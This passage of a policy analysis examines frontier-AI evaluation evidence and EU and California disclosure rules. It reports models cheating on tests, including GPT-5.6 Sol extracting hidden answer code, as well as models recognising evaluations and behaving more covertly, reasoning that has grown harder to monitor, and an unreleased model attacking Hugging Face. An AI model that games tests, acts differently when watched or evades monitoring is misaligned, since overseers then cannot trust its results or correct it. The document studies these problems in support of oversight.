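The best public evidence on whether models help novices in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together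 simulate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The trial cannot rule out that the models helped. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a large reduction in the success rate, no effect, or more than a doubling.

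The error range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in a novice's odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62.

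The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices many times more successful. It is weak evidence that they did not double novices' success, and it does not directly measure any later model. The models ran without safety classifiers, which made the test more demanding, but the participants were not expert users, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

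### Loss of control: cheating and awareness of being tested

METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes without help half the time. The measure matters for loss of control because a model that cannot work alone for long would struggle to evade its operators. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

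The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

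None of the three rules is clearly correct. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is also a worrying skill. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A regulator that received only this judgment would not know that METR's main measurement was inconclusive.

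This problem affects several models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that cheating can make a model appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task. The Decoder reports that AISI found five models cheating in cyber tests, at rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Developers should therefore disclose how often a model cheated and what its score would be under each scoring rule.

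METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of bad behaviour is hard to interpret unless testers also know whether the model recognises tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's line of closed models, the newest did best.

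The models in this study were answering a direct question, so the scores do not show that they would notice a test unprompted or behave differently because of it. Other evidence suggests that they sometimes do both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. *The Evaluation Differential* describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that changed a model's reasoning about its situation. The researchers saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed that reasoning and less when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

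A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may misbehave if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. To help a regulator judge the result, a developer can report how often the model mentioned being tested and how its behaviour changed when researchers suppressed such reasoning. This report will still miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

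### Influence: which humans the model is compared with

A persuasion score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually thorough comparison, based on four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The first experiment measured participants' agreement with UK policy positions, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person.

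The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of people they faced did. Their lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public, 5.6 over the winners of an earlier persuasion tournament and 4.6 over elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. In a later experiment, the systems beat professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9 points.

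The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the systems can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

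The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser. Compared with a control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, and canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent. About 4.5 months later, the researchers asked people to make a new donation decision and could not detect either effect. The effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points just after the AI conversations to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

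These results show that AI can be very persuasive in a text conversation that someone has agreed to have, but not that it can manipulate a population. A regulator concerned with harmful manipulation would also need to see how the systems were instructed and how many of their claims were false.

### How testing effort changes the meaning of a result

A simple calculation shows why a regulator needs to know how hard the testers tried. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real frontier models. Suppose 10 percent of new models are over a dangerous threshold. A thorough test flags 80 percent of those models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. A weak test, perhaps with less time or less skilled prompting, flags only 40 percent of the dangerous models and also wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are over the threshold and 900 are not.

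| Result | Models over the threshold | Models not over it | Chance that a model with this result is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test, alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Thorough test, no alarm | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Weak test, alarm | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Weak test, no alarm | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |

Even when the thorough test raises an alarm, the chance that the model is over the threshold is slightly below one half. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate further or add safeguards, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

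The difference between a thorough test and a weak one matters most when the test raises no alarm. The remaining chance of danger is almost three times as high after the weak test, yet after either one the developer could truthfully write "the evaluation did not indicate that the model had reached the threshold". That difference in risk can determine whether safeguards are justified. If the harm they would prevent is 20 times their cost, they are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 5 percent. The developer could then reasonably do without them after a thorough test but not after a weak one.

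The chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean result also depends on the share of new models assumed to be over the threshold. If half were over it, a thorough test that raised no alarm would leave an 18 percent chance of danger, and a weak test would leave 40 percent. As models improve and more of them cross the threshold, the same clean result leaves a higher chance of danger.

Developers cannot look up what share of dangerous models their tests catch, but they can disclose what affects it, such as the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and prompts, and whether testers retrained the model to stop it refusing. AISI has run an exercise comparing ten ways of detecting models that underperform on purpose. Similar exercises, with models whose abilities the organisers already know, could replace the 80 percent catch rate assumed here with a measured one.

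### Standards for reporting evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for such disclosures. Its checklist of 28 criteria covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report that meets the criteria gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results and a comparison with human performance. It also states which results would count for or against a dangerous capability, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

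STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a developer could describe a poor test fully and score well. The description would still be useful, because readers could see that the test was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the published reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so the study counted 23 in total. Eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, the information on which the calculation above depends.

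The reports met fewer criteria for any single test than these combined figures suggest. For its best-scoring test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4.

One of the study's examples shows how omitting a detail about a test can mislead readers. OpenAI reported the same score, 59 percent, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of virology troubleshooting. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's creators used their recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version did not show.

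The study is limited because the researchers also helped write STREAM, some of the grading was subjective, and the three reports came out before the checklist existed. Those reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so other companies probably did worse. No later study of this kind appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the system cards of 2026 are better.

Governments have also started to write guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026) in July. *Best Practice* tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they begin, to record each change they make to the test and its effect on the results, and to check automated grading against human judgment. Checking the grading matters because many tests use one AI model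 to grade another. In a joint exercise on how safely AI agents behaved, AISI and its partners found that AI graders disagreed with people in about 23 percent of cases for one model and 28 percent for another. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient.

The network's guidance covers only automated tests. It omits human uplift trials, tests of what models tend to do, attacks on safeguards and the problems specific to testing AI agents, although it refers readers to other documents for several of these. Most of the evidence that matters for the four risks comes from the kinds of test it omits. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results.

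*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes collecting published results in a common format and tracking how complete the reporting is. This would make gaps easier to see, but the cards can include only what developers and others have already published. STREAM is voluntary too, so a developer can leave out whatever it prefers not to explain. Appendix 3 of the EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers that sign the Code to run evaluations with internal validity (sound results within the test itself), external validity (results that hold outside it) and reproducibility.

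## The confidential report that EU rules ask for at release

The binding text behind the EU's rules for frontier models is *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must also record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

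Article 55 contains no capability thresholds and no rule on when a developer may release a model. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice adds a rule on when to proceed and requires each developer to set its own thresholds. Developers may rely on the chapter to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission requests. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Following the Code does not, since *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems and left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

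### From the framework to a decision

A developer that signs the chapter starts by writing a safety framework. Measure 1.1 requires it to describe and justify its "systemic risk tiers", the Code's term for thresholds, and to outline the safeguards needed at each tier. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If governments or other outsiders can influence its decisions to proceed, it must explain how.

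The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to show the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the Office should see the criteria no later than about a week before release. Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt, the developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and staff have followed it. Under Measure 1.3, this check must cover each departure from the framework and the reasons for it.

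Commitments 2 and 3 cover the risk analysis. Every signatory must analyse the risks of biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, and must look for other systemic risks, such as those to privacy or public mental health. For each risk, staff write scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather evidence from outside the model, run evaluations, and estimate how likely and severe the harm is. Measure 3.4 lets developers give this estimate as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate", so two developers can comply with estimates that the AI Office cannot compare.

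The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, its risk tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical, the top threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore needs a higher tier in the framework it sends to the AI Office, unless that document already has one.

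Under Measure 4.1, a developer may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four that every signatory must analyse. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets no tiers for it. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release concerns safeguards and does not remove the requirement to set tiers. The AI Office may have received an unredacted version of the framework that does contain them.

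When the developer applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, abilities that testers failed to draw out, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin. If a tier begins when 40 percent of novices can plan a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and the developer measures 30 percent, the gap of ten percentage points has to cover all three. Whether it is wide enough depends largely on how thorough the test was.

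Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it is foreseeable that they soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

The rule also covers development and internal use, but developers need less evidence at those stages. They must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance. The full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, unless the lighter tests or an incident prompt an earlier one. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months based only on automated tests.

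### What the Model Report must contain

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report for each model that a signatory places on the EU market, although one report may cover several closely related models. The report and the framework together contain answers to most of the six questions for a decision record.

| Question | What the developer must give the AI Office | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| What did the evaluation find? | All results relevant to the systemic risks, how testers drew out the model's abilities and scored them, comparisons with people where applicable, and at least five random samples from each relevant test | 7.3 |
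| Against which threshold? | The tiers or other criteria, with a justification | 1.1, 4.1 |
| Which safeguards? | All safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures | 7.3 |
| What risk remained? | Risk estimates, a comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out, and a detailed case that the risk is acceptable | 7.2, 7.3 |
| What did the developer decide? | A description of how it decided to proceed | 7.2 |
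| Who decided, and on whose advice? | The division of responsibilities, and whether outsiders' input informed the decision | 1.1, 7.2, 8.1 |

Measure 7.2 covers the reasoning and has three parts. In the first, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. The AI Office needs to know how much room for error the developer left, so a statement that the model "did not reach" a threshold would not be enough.

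The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A useful condition is one that somebody can check. For example, a developer might write that its justification on cyber risk fails if outside experts can defeat its filters in less than a day's work. The UK AI Security Institute defeated the filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and under such a condition a finding like that would oblige the developer to update its report. A condition such as "if the risk becomes materially higher" would be much harder to enforce, but Measure 7.2 does not clearly exclude it.

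The last part must describe how the developer decided to proceed, including whether governments or other external actors informed the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators did. If no outside evaluator tested the model, Measure 7.4 requires the developer to explain why it met the conditions for going without one.

Measure 7.2 does not expressly require the developer to name the person who decided or to report disagreement among its staff. OpenAI could write that its chief executive approved a release after considering the Safety Advisory Group's view, without disclosing that the group had advised against it. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk management and provide the information on request, so the AI Office could find out, but only if officials knew to ask.

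Commitment 8 is more useful to the Office on the sixth question. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a developer has met the measure if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. That executive does not need the power to veto a release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, gives developers a detailed checklist for this measure because it is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

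The Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a developer that holds a model back does not have to file one. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had no reason under Commitment 7 to send the AI Office the figures missing from the public account, such as how often the model had exceeded its authorised scope. Officials would have to request them separately.

### Filing dates, updates and incidents

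| What the developer sends the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of approving the update; at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |
| First report of serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
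| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |

A developer may delay the Model Report only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Measure 7.7 requires the interim report to contain the developer's reasons, under Measure 7.2, for considering the model safe, and any information about wider changes in the risk landscape. It need not contain the test results and safeguards described under Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks after a release, the Office may therefore have the developer's reasons without the evidence to check them.

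The Code gives developers the same three weeks to file the report when they publish a model's weights, although nobody can recall the copies that people download in that time.

The developer may redact the copy it sends to the AI Office only if national security law requires it to. Trade secrets are not a ground for redaction, because Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Office to keep them confidential. The Office therefore gets much more information than readers of a system card, although an American developer might have to leave out some cyber or weapons findings if US law classifies them.

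Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The grounds include one of its own stated conditions coming true, a serious incident, a near miss, or new evidence that its tests did not reflect real use. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as giving it new tools, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For other causes, it only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time".

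The six-month rule has an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and introduce no materially new way for harm to occur. The exception saves work on minor releases, but it works only if the benchmarks measure the relevant change. A model with the same scores but a stronger tendency to evade its operators should not qualify, and the developer would have to test for that tendency to detect it.

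The incident deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring can report long after the incident without missing a deadline. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer has done. The developer must also investigate the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and give its findings no later than the final report. The Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

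*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and notes that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. The article also warns that future incidents may escape the duty. One possible gap is the Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model", which excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Code extends incident reporting to a model's whole life, including development, but the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict.

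### What the public sees

Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Measure 10.2 requires the summary of a Model Report to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

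The summary does not have to include the Measure 7.2 material. An outside researcher may learn that a developer found a moderate cyber risk and added filters, but not what safety margin it left, what would change its judgment or how it made the decision. Disclosing how the decision was made carries little obvious security risk, and a developer could do so voluntarily. For example, telling the public that a board committee reviewed a release would not help anyone attack a computer network.

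### Who signed, and what others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains the commitments on release decisions, so xAI has made the same ones as OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and the chapter is relevant only to those with models that pose systemic risk.

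Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code would hold back innovation and that the EU had taken the wrong approach to AI (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not specify what those means must be. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code informs the Commission's assessment, so a non-signatory that offers much less than the Code requires would struggle to defend its approach.

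Even so, the difference is considerable in practice. Meta has not promised to file a Model Report by release day, to list the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, or to describe how it reached its decision. Article 55 does not expressly require any of these steps and sets no filing date. If Meta does not volunteer the information, the AI Office has to request it, perhaps after people have started using the model.

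### Who should set the criteria

The developer writes the release criteria, applies them and decides whether to release the model. It does not need the AI Office's approval and can release the model before officials read its report. The Office can intervene afterwards by demanding documents, running its own evaluations or requesting corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

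Developers' discretion has some limits. They must justify their criteria, and their frameworks must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. But best practice means whatever developers of these models generally accept, so the industry influences the standard each developer must meet.

The AI Office has also begun to narrow developers' choices through the way it interprets the rules. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, it discussed marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer accept a risk because rival models already create most of it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office considers these clauses acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. OpenAI has a provision that looks like such a clause, because it allows the company to lower safeguards after a rival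 releases a comparable model without them.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that more access to documents will not solve the main problem. A safety claim depends on judgments about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers make these judgments themselves and often present them as technical matters. The Office then enforces the law using definitions it did not write and cannot easily compare.

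Two of her examples come from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes three tasks out of ten, fails three and refuses four, it scores 70 percent under this rule and 30 percent if refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose to risk overstating the danger. Martino Lena considers that defensible, but OpenAI does not identify the rule as a choice anywhere in the card.

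In the other example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but it still released the model and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. It said it would not accept a further loss of reliability in monitoring. Better measurement could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but it could not determine how much deterioration is tolerable.

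Martino Lena also points to Anthropic, which did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release and a few days later committed to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic could have made either decision in good faith or for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Her remedy is a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where developers make such choices. Developers would enter each decision and the principles behind it. The Office could see which developers repeatedly differ from the rest and ask them why, but it would not prescribe the decisions. She proposes adding this to the next revision of the Code.

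Parts of the Code already cover Martino Lena's examples. Measure 7.3 requires developers to report how they scored their evaluations, which should include how they treated refusals. Measure 7.5 mentions reasoning that has become harder for humans to read as an example of what to report. Measure 7.4 requires a developer to explain why it chose its evaluator, though not why it rejected another. The AI Office may therefore know more than her argument suggests. But a developer can describe a scoring rule without saying why it preferred that rule, and neither the public nor rival developers see the description. The taxonomy would add most in those two respects.

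GovAI found a similar problem in the narrower area of biological risk. Developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report this risk, and their different methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. GovAI also notes that evaluations have focused on ordinary public release and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. These programmes may give selected users a model with a different biological risk.

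The best argument for leaving the criteria to developers is that fixed numbers quickly become outdated. The AI Act's compute threshold is an example. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models were expected to exceed the threshold within a few years, so it might soon stop singling out the most advanced ones. A legal limit on a virology score could become outdated even faster, because a test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones once every new model passes it.

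Knowledge and staffing are also reasons to let developers set the thresholds. Developers have full access to the model and can revise a threshold when a better test appears, without waiting for legislation. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The drafting chairs had recommended 100 for that unit. If the Office had to set and defend every threshold, it would have fewer people to check developers' evidence.

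Another argument for letting developers set their own criteria is that it keeps them responsible. After a disaster, a developer that had met a government standard could point to it, whereas one that had written its own justification would have to defend it. Self-set criteria also need not be weak. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice, though it assessed the text and not how well companies have followed it.

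These arguments are persuasive against fixing detailed thresholds in law, but less so against outside scrutiny of the thresholds developers choose, because developers profit from release and have loosened their own commitments before. Measure 1.3 requires a developer to explain each change to its framework, but the change can take effect without the AI Office's agreement. Martino Lena herself accepts that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target while the technology is changing so fast. Her taxonomy is compatible with most of the case for developer discretion, since it would require companies to disclose their choices without making the choices for them. It would mean more paperwork for developers and more reading for the AI Office, which has limited staff.

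The argument for letting developers release models without approval is weakest when the developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them to correct a problem later. The AI Office would need the full report before the weights are published, and the Code does not require that.

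## What US state laws make developers publish and file

Under the EU Code, developers give a regulator the detailed account of a release in confidence. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes developers publish everything it requires them to disclose about a release, while their confidential filings cover internal use and accidents. State officials therefore learn little more about a release than the public does, unless they investigate.

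SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then convened the working group behind the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues set out the "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on the report.

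### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the computing threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

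Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic notice with each model, report serious incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and face no fine under the act for ignoring these requirements.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the harms that California, New York and Illinois all list, such as the model escaping control. Risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form do not count.

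The list covers helping a person make a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The bill's July 2025 version also covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack. Under the enacted wording, a model that made human hackers far more effective could fall outside the definition.

SB 53 mostly leaves out influence risk too, because its list omits manipulation. The nearest entries are extortion and theft by false pretense, since both can involve deception. A model that carried out a fraud without human direction and took more than $1 billion in one incident would qualify. A fraud directed by people would not, and neither would a political influence campaign alone, however many people it misled. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation therefore goes beyond what SB 53 requires.

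### The published framework

A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, several of which bear directly on release decisions. The developer must describe how it defines thresholds and tests models against them, how it applies safeguards in response to the results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The act does not define "extensively". The developer must also describe its use of outside assessors, its internal governance, and how it manages the risks of internal use.

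SB 53 sets no threshold and does not forbid the release of a model that has crossed the developer's own. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it might comply by writing only that senior staff weigh the test results along with other considerations.

However, the developer must comply with whatever it writes, so its voluntary promises become enforceable. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to halting development at a certain threshold risks a penalty if it carries on, while a company that commits only to "consider" halting faces little risk of one.

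OpenAI's halt rule is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework. That document relies on the Preparedness Framework to say who decides. Whether California could enforce the halt rule may depend on whether a court treated the two documents as one framework.

A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text does not clearly stop a company from relaxing a threshold on 1 March, releasing a model under the new threshold on 10 March, and explaining the change on 31 March.

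### The transparency report and the missing reasons

The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer has to give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with details such as the languages the model supports. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
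- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model

The developer can put all this in its system card. Deployment means making the model available to any third party for use, so even a release limited to a few business partners requires a transparency report. A developer doesn't have to publish one when it gives a model to outsiders mainly for testing or when it withholds a model, so OpenAI owed no report on GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the planned release.

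The act does not define "summary". A developer could report that its tests showed no sign of a dangerous capability and leave out the number of attempts, the error range and how hard the testers tried. It could also meet the requirement to report on outside evaluators by stating that two organisations tested the model for a week, without naming them.

Nothing in this list requires the developer to explain why it released the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July text, describes disclosure requirements that the enacted law omits. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasoning, how it reached the decision, and any limitations of the assessments it relied on. It would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers got before release, whether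 they were independent, and what limits it had placed on them.

Under the dropped duty, a developer that thought its safeguards were good enough could have avoided giving an explanation by saying that the release posed no catastrophic risk. Even so, the duty would have given the public much of the fifth and sixth answers in the decision record for the releases that matter most.

The same committee's September 2025 analysis lists other changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Lawmakers removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several reporting categories to incidents that cause actual harm. They also moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential ones.

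### What goes to the state in confidence

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. Cal OES runs an online portal for these summaries and for incident reports. Both are exempt from public records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

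These are the only regular filings under SB 53 about models that the public has never seen. They could cover a model that a developer has withheld for safety reasons but still uses in its own research. The duty is to summarize "any assessment", so the office receives a summary only if the developer has made an assessment. But the developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and a developer that skips an assessment it promised there breaks the law.

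SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

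The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it. It is the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt or any property is damaged.

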